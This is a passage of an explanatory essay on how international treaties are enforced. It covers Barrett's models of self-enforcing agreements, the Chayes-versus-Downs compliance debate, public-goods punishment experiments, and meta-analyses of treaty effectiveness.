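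Many mandates bind far more than two states. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce. In his models, these treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. A simple case with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose each of 100 countries can restrain itself, for instance by cutting its pollution. A country that does so loses 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. If all 100 do it, each receives 400 and loses 10, for a net gain of 390. But a country that acts alone loses 10 and receives only 4.

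Now suppose each country decides whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories restrain themselves whenever doing so benefits them as a group. Two signatories would each receive 8 at a cost of 10, so they would not restrain themselves. Three would each receive 12, a net gain of 2, so a treaty among three works. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves and the country that left would lose its net gain of 2. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it receives 12 without restraining itself outside the treaty and would gain only 16 − 10 = 6 inside.

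The treaty therefore stops at three members, which gain only 2 each, while the 97 outsiders gain 12 each. The total gain is 1,170. Universal restraint would have produced 39,000, so the treaty yields 3 percent of the possible gain.

Higher stakes don't solve this, because a smaller group will then carry on without a country that leaves, so each country has less reason to stay. If each country's restraint were worth only 1.5 to everyone instead of 4, it would take seven signatories to make restraint worthwhile, and the treaty would capture 7 percent of a much smaller total. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often harder to achieve where it would bring the largest gains.

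All 100 countries could sign the treaty and threaten to abandon it if anyone cheated. A country that cheats gains 6 in the first round, because it saves 10 but loses the 4 it gained from its own restraint. If the others then abandoned the treaty, it would lose 390 in every later round. The folk theorems, a set of results in game theory, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any agreement with threats like this.

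Carrying out the threat would hurt the other 99 countries. With one cheater, they still gain 386 each, and they would have to give that up to punish a breach that reduced each one's payoff by 4. They would almost certainly meet and agree to keep cooperating. Barrett objects to the folk theorems on this ground, because they assume that the parties cannot renegotiate, and states often renegotiate treaties. When three or more parties can renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that secures full cooperation.

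Countries can hide free riding by negotiating a treaty so modest that everyone will sign it. Every country then takes part, but they all do too little.

### Who pays for the punishment

States might choose a penalty that hurts them less, such as a trade ban on the violator. Suppose a ban would bring the cheater back into line for one round, and the countries imposing it would lose 50 in total. The other 99 countries would gain 4 each, or 396 in total. But a country that imposed the ban alone would lose 50 to gain 4, so each would rather leave it to someone else. Punishing a free rider is therefore itself a public good on which countries can free ride. Outcasting has the same problem.

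Restraint is also harder to enforce when the penalty must be severe. A violator gains more from a larger breach, so deterring it takes a stiffer penalty, which usually does more harm to the countries imposing it. Barrett concludes that governments can easily threaten a huge punishment but will find it hard to make the threat believable.

Threats to restrict trade have sometimes been credible because the states making them had their own reasons to carry them out. According to Barrett, members of the Montreal Protocol had an interest in keeping out non-members' products because production of ozone-depleting chemicals would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. If most countries belong and trade mainly with one another, joining becomes attractive in itself, and each government wants to do what most others are doing.

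A treaty also has to stop members from leaving. States can usually withdraw lawfully after giving notice, so a penalty that applies only to members gives a state that wants to violate the treaty a reason to leave. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a new climate treaty would have to enforce both participation and compliance. He also warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce both might lack credibility and legitimacy.

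Governments may even prefer weak penalties. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) suggests that this happens in trade. Leaders expect that they too will someday want to break the rules to please a domestic industry, perhaps in a recession. They therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when it matters to them. This may leave each leader better off even if the country's consumers are not.

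### Help the violator or punish it

All of this assumes that states break their promises on purpose. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argued that they seldom do. They started from the assumption that states tend to keep their treaties, but admitted that nobody could prove it. As an example, they asked how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

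They gave three reasons for thinking the assumption plausible. First, governments have limited time, and following an existing rule takes less of it than repeatedly weighing the rule's advantages and disadvantages. Second, states can refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and they spend years shaping the ones they sign. Third, officials feel bound by the law, and anyone in a bureaucracy who proposes to break it openly has to do a lot to persuade colleagues.

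On this view, most apparent breaches have other causes. Treaty language may be ambiguous, so each side can honestly believe it is complying. A state may also lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covered, mostly because developing countries lacked the expertise. Compliance may also take time, since a government cannot remake an industry as soon as it ratifies a treaty.

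If a state breaks an agreement because it is confused, incapable or slow, others can help it more by clarifying the rules, lending it experts and money, and publishing what everyone is doing than by punishing it. Chayes and Chayes considered sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also thought treaties could survive a good deal of cheating, much as a motorway speed limit survives drivers who go ten miles an hour over it.

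The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the national territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

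This is good evidence that a treaty can survive a deliberate violation, but weaker evidence that persuasion alone is enough. Chayes and Chayes also report that the United States tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. Withholding something the violator wants is a form of pressure, even if the state doing it never calls it a sanction.

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was generally high and that enforcement had played little part in it, but they disputed that this showed enforcement to be unnecessary. They imagined a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, finds few in either place and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have chosen easier music. Governments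 likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break.

High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties are shallow. Deeper treaties make cheating more attractive, as Downs and colleagues showed with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 percent. Larger cuts require longer punishments, and even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

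In this model, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, regardless of the harm to the victim. The law of countermeasures instead ties the size of the response to the victim's injury, so a lawful response may be too small to deter a violator that gains far more than any victim loses.

Downs and colleagues offer suggestive historical evidence. The first American-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Its successor would have allowed the two countries' nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, countries repeatedly violated the more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations and did very little about those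 it knew of or suspected, because domestic politics discouraged a response. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in the title of a 1961 article, which asked what comes after detection.

Some of their naval examples are weaker than they look. They count the huge Japanese battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty. They also count two American aircraft carriers that exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons. The US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. This seems more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

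Some deep agreements have had no enforcer, which is a harder problem for the enforcement school. The treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated a class of missiles in Europe and cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet system was collapsing and Moscow might have made some of the cuts anyway, so the treaties may have changed less than they seemed to. They may be right, but a critic can always lower the estimate of what a treaty changed. Later researchers have looked for statistical ways to separate a treaty's effect from governments' choice of which treaties to join.

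The two schools come closest to agreeing about oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water instead. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. An inspector in port could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the case for transparency. But a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and easy inspection and the threat of detention would each have had little effect without the other.

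The enforcement school has the stronger argument when an agreement requires states to refrain from something. Chayes and Chayes themselves point out that every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so incapacity does not excuse a violation. Stopping an activity also usually takes less time than building a new regulatory system. The remaining causes of non-compliance are ambiguity, which careful drafting can reduce, and deliberate cheating. A state may still need help to restrain private companies on its territory, so the managerial remedies keep some value.

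### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

A state can also suffer for a breach without anyone organising a sanction. Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, argued in *How International Law Works* (2008) that states comply because of reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Under reciprocity, the other states stop keeping their side of the bargain, and they lose little by doing so if their restraint was only worthwhile in exchange for the violator's. Retaliation is meant to punish the violator, even though it also hurts the state that retaliates. Reputation is what others believe about a state's willingness to keep its word, and future partners will demand better terms from a state with a bad reputation or refuse to deal with it.

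To add reputation to the two-state model, suppose that a cheater, once discovered, also loses 1 in every round because other governments trust it less. Its payoff after discovery falls from 1 to 0, and the discount factor needed for restraint falls from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. With a four-round lag, the required discount factor falls from 0.84 to about 0.80. This makes restraint easier to sustain, and the other states lose nothing, since they are only protecting themselves.

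But a state may still break an agreement when the gain outweighs the damage to its reputation. Guzman himself expected reputation to matter least where the stakes are highest, as in war and arms control. A state may also have separate reputations in different fields, so cheating on a weapons treaty may do little harm to its standing as a borrower or trading partner. The risk of a bad reputation also doesn't deter a government that already has one.

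Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, also American law professors, were more sceptical in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They argued that what looks like obedience to international law is mostly states pursuing their interests. Those interests may happen to coincide, a powerful state may coerce a weak one, states may want to coordinate on a common rule, or two states may restrain each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On this account, the law describes the resulting behaviour but does little to cause it. Goldsmith and Posner especially doubted that large multilateral treaties solve prisoner's dilemmas, which fits Barrett's arithmetic.

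The sceptics can accept that states usually comply. Beth Simmons, a political scientist who reviewed the competing theories, noted that some leading realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. But almost any act of compliance can be explained as self-interest after the fact. Chayes and Chayes objected that no calculation can show, without circular reasoning, whether a state kept a promise only because doing so served its interests.

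A treaty can also change what is in a state's interest. The sceptics argued that without a treaty on missile defences, the United States would have answered a Soviet system with a limited military or political move, but that the same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the board and put cooperation at risk for years. So even by their reasoning, a written promise can make an act more damaging to the state that commits it, by establishing what counts as a betrayal, though the damage may not be enough to deter the act.

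### How expected enforcement shapes the bargain

States consider whether an agreement will hold before they decide what to sign. In Fearon's model, they first bargain over which deal to adopt and then face the problem of enforcing it. If they expect that no deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may refuse to talk, discuss how to improve monitoring, or sign something vague for political effect. Scholars who study serious negotiations may therefore find that fear of cheating played little part in them, because where that fear was overwhelming, serious negotiations never began.

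How the gains are divided also affects whether a deal will last. In the two-state example, mutual restraint gives each side 3. If one side bargains its way to 4 and leaves the other with 2, the disadvantaged state needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75 to keep the agreement, up from 0.5. A state that would suffer badly without any deal will tolerate a worse share, but an unequal treaty between equals is fragile.

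Fearon's least expected result is that patience can delay agreement. The longer states expect a treaty to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more each has to gain by holding out for better terms. In his example, winning the bargaining makes a deal 20 percent better, and both governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the worst case, they have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. If they discounted the future by only 5 percent, the same formula would give a chance of about 39 percent.

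The result depends partly on his assumption that the states have only two deals to choose from, and he acknowledged that compromise offers may shorten the delay. The result still suggests a trade-off for negotiators. An agreement that expires after a few years is easier to reach because less is at stake in its terms, but governments lose less future cooperation if they break it.

### Five conditions for credible enforcement

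Shallow mandates do not need enforcement, since nobody has much reason to break them. When a mandate requires a real sacrifice, these models and disputes suggest that a threatened response has to meet five conditions.

1. Timely detection. The others must discover the breach before the violator has collected too much, and before any decisive advantage is complete.
2. Attribution. They must be able to show who did it and that it was a breach. Chayes and Chayes observed that a detached observer often cannot tell whether a state has violated an ambiguous treaty.
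3. An actor with the means. Somebody must have something to withhold or some way to intervene, as Nicaragua did not.
4. An actor with the will. That state or group must prefer carrying out the threat to letting the matter drop, even after counting its own losses and the chance that others will act instead.
5. A cost above the gain from cheating. The response must leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

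The fifth condition depends on the other four, because a government considering a breach will discount a penalty that may never come. Suppose that timely detection, attribution, means and will each have an independent 80 percent chance of being present. The chance of having all four is then about 41 percent, so the penalty would have to be about 2.4 times the expected gain to deter a government that simply weighs the odds.

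## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with and without punishment

A threat deters only if somebody will accept the loss involved in carrying it out, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone will. Economists test this by paying people to play games in which cheating is profitable and punishing a cheater costs money.

### The public goods game

In the usual version, four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens, which they can later exchange for cash. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who put in nothing.

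Each of the four players starts with 20 tokens and can keep them or contribute them to a shared project. Every token contributed pays 0.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 but the group receives 1.6 in total. A player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20 tokens, and if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others get 24 each. Countries deciding whether to cut their pollution face the same incentives.

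Playing a fixed number of rounds shouldn't increase cooperation if everyone is selfish and thinks ahead. In the last round, nobody can gain later cooperation by cooperating now, so everybody free rides. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of twelve public goods games in which players at first contributed 40 to 60 percent of their tokens on average. In the final round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

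### Paying to punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, economists at the University of Zurich, tested whether punishment would stop this decline. In early 1996 they recruited 112 students, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Students earned an average of 41 Swiss francs, then about $32, for a session of about two hours.

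Some students kept the same three partners for all ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled the others after every round. If a student in a reshuffled group paid to punish someone, any improvement in that person's behaviour would probably benefit somebody else. Selfish players would never pay for this, so nobody would fear punishment and contributions would be as low as without it.

The students behaved quite differently. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in the working paper of the same title, gave these average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

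| Partners | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students in the groups that stayed together played both with and without punishment. In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of them contributed everything, while in the last round without it, 53 percent contributed nothing.

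Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, so the expectation of punishment caused much of the change. Students also punished larger breaches more severely. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings as a result.

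Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. A threat that would be irrational to carry out can still be credible if the people making it are likely to get angry enough to do it anyway. In a follow-up published in 2002, they ensured that no two players met twice, so punishers could not benefit later if the people they punished became more cooperative. Cooperation again flourished when players could punish each other and broke down when they could not.

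This seriously challenges the prediction that everyone will leave punishment to someone else, but the students could punish cheaply. Other experimenters varied the price of punishment in groups of three. At one extreme, a punisher paid 1 token to take 3 from the target, and at the other, 3 tokens to take 1. Cooperation lasted only when punishment was cheap for the punisher and severe for the target. Even then, players lost more through punishment than they gained from the extra cooperation. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* acknowledges that such losses sometimes outweigh the gains, but suggests that groups are likely to gain overall if they interact for longer or coordinate their punishment. Economic sanctions can be expensive for the states that impose them, so the students' willingness to punish at a low price may be weak evidence of how governments would behave.

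Players can also share the cost of punishment by paying into a common fund used to punish free riders. In one experiment, such funds emerged only when they were also used to punish players who had refused to pay into them. A similar approach for states would be to sanction governments that decline to join in sanctions.

### Choosing a group that can punish

The students in Zurich had no say in whether others could punish them, whereas states usually have a choice because they can refuse to sign a treaty. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave players a similar choice in a 2006 experiment with 84 participants in seven groups of twelve.

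In each of 30 rounds, players chose to join a community with sanctions or one without, then played the public goods game with the other members of that community. After the game, players in the community with sanctions could spend a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one as a reward.

Only about a third of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round, but 93 percent did in the last. By then, its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the community without sanctions. They also earned more after the cost of sanctions, 51.4 tokens compared with 41.9.

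The original experiment had only seven groups, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). In Bologna, Nuremberg, Utrecht, Valencia and Zurich, the original findings passed every test the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players chose sanctions in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the advantage in earnings was too small to distinguish from chance. Members of the community with sanctions still contributed far more in all seven cities. The pandemic forced the researchers to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, so it remains unclear whether the result holds outside Europe.

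The result is less encouraging for treaties than it looks, because each project paid only the members of its own community. A player who avoided sanctions therefore also gave up a share of what the cooperators produced. But a country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' emission cuts. The experiment is better evidence for outcasting, in which cooperators can keep the benefits to themselves. It also can't separate the effect of punishment from that of rewards.

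### When players punish cooperators

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities, including Muscat, Minsk, Seoul and Chengdu. Students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. A player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member of the group.

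Punishment raised contributions by a statistically detectable amount in eleven of the sixteen cities. The average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 18.0 in Boston, from 4.9 to 14.1 in Melbourne and from 8.0 to 13.9 in Chengdu. In Muscat it was 10.0 without punishment and 9.9 with it, and in Athens it was 6.4 and 5.7.

Students in every city punished free riders to a broadly similar degree. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Low contributors have less reason to contribute more if others may also punish them for cooperating.

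Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. Players didn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects, and across the sixteen cities players who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperators. Some players may also have wanted to dominate others, resented people who make others look bad, or wanted to make an equal contributor give more.

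Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment works better alongside strong formal institutions and is a poor substitute for them. This would be a problem for international agreements, which depend on informal punishment because they lack formal enforcement. But the correlations come from students in sixteen cities, and governments may not treat one another the way strangers from their countries do in a laboratory.

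Governments usually know who has sanctioned them, which makes it easier to retaliate against the right party. In an experiment published in 2008, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players see who had punished them and retaliate. The players became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation declined.

Giving specific people the power to punish seems to help. In later experiments, Fehr and his co-authors found that antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges, the nearest laboratory equivalent of an authorised enforcer, decided the sanctions.

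### Games designed like treaties

A state can free ride on a treaty by refusing to join or by joining and then cheating. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports an experiment that gave players both options. Enforcing compliance among members raised it significantly when participation was also enforced, but did not improve it otherwise. This supports Barrett's argument that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance.

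In experiments on voluntary coalitions, David McEvoy found in *Paying to Punish on a free ride* that free-riding outsiders were as likely as members to punish a member who broke its commitment. The outsiders had an interest in doing so because they shared in whatever the members produced.

Enforcement can also make a treaty harder to start if members have to pay for it. In the earlier example of a hundred polluting countries, a treaty needed three members to be worthwhile. If paying for enforcement raised each member's cost from 10 to 13, it would need a fourth. When McEvoy (2008) and his co-authors tested groups whose members could cheat and had to finance their own enforcement, total contributions to the public good fell. A group needed more members before it could form, and many who joined cheated anyway. Contributions rose significantly under a rule that the group would form only if every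 player joined.

### Deposits that violators forfeit

Each state could instead pay a deposit when it joins an agreement and get the money back only if it complies. Nobody would then have to find something to withhold from a violator after the breach.

In the four-player game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens ends up 12 tokens better off, because contributing them would return only 8. The prospect of losing a 13-token deposit therefore makes cheating unprofitable, even for a selfish player.

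Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, had players decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they chose their contributions. If too few joined, those who had paid got their deposits back and everyone played the ordinary game. When the agreement required everyone to join, players achieved nearly all the possible gains. When it could take effect with only some of them, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made matters worse.

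If an agreement takes effect only when everyone joins, no one can free ride by staying out, because a single refusal stops the agreement. In a laboratory, the software enforces this rule. States could renegotiate it after a refusal, and the state refusing to join would know this.

*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits still worked well when players were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. Even deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable helped. In the four-player game, cheating would still bring a net gain of 7 tokens with a deposit of 5. Cherry and McEvoy suggest that paying even a small deposit helps players coordinate. A player who sees the others pay may have more reason to expect them to contribute.

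McEvoy's *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* considers deposits as a way to make penalties credible. They help because the violator has already paid the money. But somebody has to hold it and decide who has complied. If the violator can block that decision, as a permanent member can in the Security Council, the deposit won't deter it. Rich states could also afford to lose a deposit that poor ones couldn't raise, so each state's deposit would have to reflect what it stood to gain by cheating.

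These experiments set many of the agreement's terms in advance, whereas governments negotiate their own targets. In a climate experiment in which groups approved pledges by majority vote, most participants joined and did what they had pledged, but they pledged too little. Fines for missed pledges would give cautious players another reason to pledge less. Downs and colleagues similarly suspected that high compliance with real treaties may reflect how little those treaties require.

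### A catastrophe as the enforcer

Some agreements might not need anyone to punish violators because a violation would bring disaster on everyone, including the violator. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with students in Germany playing in groups of ten.

Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players could propose a target and make pledges beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

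A fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the others contributed their shares, a player who withheld one expensive chip saved €1 and lost €15. This made the game a coordination problem, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others do. Cooperation could still fail, because a player who expected the others to fall short would see contributing as a waste of money.

Most groups reached the threshold, and groups did about as well when players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. But cooperation collapsed when Barrett and Dannenberg told players only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips.

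The players' incentives explain the difference. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player (1 percent of €15). Each player also receives €0.05 from the chip. A player who buys an expensive chip therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the group gains €2, so players have the same incentive not to contribute as in the public goods game.

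The uncertainty doesn't have to disappear completely. With a range of *R* chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than it costs if *R* is below about 16. In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

Groups can fail to cooperate even when they know the threshold they must reach. Manfred Milinski and colleagues had earlier given groups of six students €40 each and asked every group to collect €120 over ten rounds. When a group that failed had a 90 percent chance of losing its members' remaining money, five of ten groups succeeded. When the chance of loss was 50 percent, one group in ten succeeded, and when it was 10 percent, none did. These players could not discuss targets or make pledges, which may be why they did worse than the players in Barrett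 and Dannenberg's experiment.

Few international agreements restrict conduct that would bring catastrophe on the violator once it passed a known threshold. A state that secretly builds a forbidden weapon may expect to gain from it, even if the weapon makes everyone else less safe. A danger can deter violations without an enforcer only if governments roughly agree where it begins and believe that crossing that threshold would hurt them too.

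### From students to governments

The incentives in these games resemble those of many treaties. A party that exercises restraint bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone, and the same is true of a party that punishes a violator. The experiments are therefore useful for comparing rules, such as those on whether an agreement should start with partial membership, but much less useful for predicting how often governments would comply.

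A student in Zurich risked only a few francs, but a government may think its survival depends on having a forbidden weapon, which would make cheating far more tempting. Retaliation could also cause a recession or a war, and the anger that led students to give up a little money to punish others may not persuade a cabinet to take that risk. On the other hand, governments can negotiate, and they expect to deal with one another for much longer than ten rounds.

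The players also had equal power, because they all started each round with the same number of tokens and could reduce another player's earnings at the same price. Countries don't all have equal power, and Antigua could not impose losses on the United States the way one student could on another.

The experimenters also solved the problem of detection by showing players, after every round, exactly how much each member of their group had contributed. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner removed that certainty in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), in which a player who had contributed sometimes appeared to have given nothing. Harsher punishment raised contributions and earnings when records were accurate. When records were unreliable, players with the ordinary option to punish earned less than when nobody could punish, and their earnings recovered only when the available punishment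 was much harsher.

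## Statistical studies of compliance

Fehr and Gächter tested whether punishment raised contributions by running their experiment with and without it. Researchers can't do that with treaties, so they have to compare states that accepted an obligation with states that didn't, or one state's conduct before and after it accepted. In both cases the governments chose whether and when to accept.

### When choosing a treaty looks like obeying it

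Suppose a treaty forbids a restriction on trade but has no effect. Of 100 countries, 50 have stable economies and would impose the restriction in 10 percent of years. The other 50 have unstable economies and would impose it in 60 percent of years. Joining is easy for a stable country, so 40 of those join, along with 10 of the unstable ones. The members impose the restriction in 20 percent of years and the non-members in 50 percent. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that the treaty cut restrictions by more than half.

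If researchers can measure how stable countries are, they can compare treaty members with equally stable non-members and avoid mistaking the effect of stability for an effect of the treaty. But the difference that matters may be something nobody can measure, such as a finance minister's determination. Unmeasured differences usually make treaties look more effective than they are, because the governments most likely to comply are also the most likely to join.

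The best-known argument over whether unenforced promises restrain governments concerns the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict payments for everyday international business without the Fund's approval. They may not, for example, deny an importer the foreign currency to pay a supplier abroad. Members could put off accepting the article indefinitely, and many waited for decades. In 2000 Beth Simmons compared members that had accepted it with those that hadn't, and found that those that had were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for differences in their economies. The Fund hardly ever punished a breach, so this looked like good evidence that a promise can restrain a government without an enforcer.

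Jana von Stein, another political scientist, replied in 2005 that the Fund's staff encouraged governments to accept the article once they seemed able to comply with it. She argued that the treaty mostly screened countries and did little to constrain them. When she estimated the decision to accept and later conduct together in one statistical model, to allow for unmeasured causes of both, little of the treaty's apparent effect remained.

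Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection was a problem but pointed out that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's model depended on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes were distributed. Instead, they matched countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that hadn't, and found an effect close to the one Simmons had first reported.

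Matching can adjust only for measured characteristics, so it can't remove the effect of a finance minister's determination. Von Stein's approach tries to, but it relies on assumptions about the minister that nobody can check. Article VIII probably had some effect, but a simple comparison of members with non-members seems to exaggerate it.

Screening is useful in finance, where a lender may want to know which governments are reliable, but it is of little use when a mandate is meant to restrain governments that would otherwise misbehave.

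### A synthesis of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to assess treaties in general, whereas the dispute over Article VIII concerned a single promise. They used the methods that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and found 224. Only 82 of these reported enough detail for their results to be pooled in a meta-analysis. The synthesis covered 53 treaties.

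Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The pooled results showed no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, adds that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including an increase in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which wasn't about children, was associated with a fall in child labour.

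Hoffman and colleagues compared four kinds of clause in treaties outside trade and finance. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to help. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement mechanisms are unlikely to be worth the effort.

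This is the broadest statistical support for the enforcement school, and Hoffman's team planned the comparison in advance rather than finding the result by trying many. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published research plan, listed a comparison by enforcement mechanism. But the plan counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, while the later summary gives only sanctions and expulsion as examples. The result could easily depend on which mechanisms count as enforcement.

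The synthesis has bigger problems, and the title of its summary overstates what it found. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show an effect, which are very different conclusions. If ten small studies of arms limits give results scattered around zero, the limits may be useless or the studies may be too weak to detect an effect.

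The team converted the results to Z-statistics to compare outcomes as different as trade flows and torture. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. The same effect gives a Z of 1 in a study with 100 observations and a Z of 10 in an otherwise identical study with 10,000. Economists who study trade often have records for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while researchers who study arms control may have a few dozen cases. Differences in the amount of data could therefore explain part of the gap between trade treaties and the rest.

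Human rights treaties present a further difficulty because the standards for measuring abuse change over time. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they counted as one, so a country whose police behaved a little better each decade could keep the same poor score. When he corrected for this, ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with better conduct instead of worse. The finding on oversight and transparency clauses may have the same problem, since closer monitoring tends to increase the number of recorded violations. Nearly every country has also ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which leaves researchers almost no countries to compare its members with.

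A treaty can also change the behaviour of states that never join it. If members of an environmental agreement force manufacturers to develop a clean substitute, non-members will buy it too. A comparison of members with non-members would then show little difference, even though the agreement had worked.

Selection also affects comparisons, as much between clauses as between treaties. Governments may accept the threat of expulsion mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case an enforcement clause is a sign of willing parties as well as a cause of compliance. Drafters may insist on close oversight where they expect cheating, which would make oversight look useless even if it helped.

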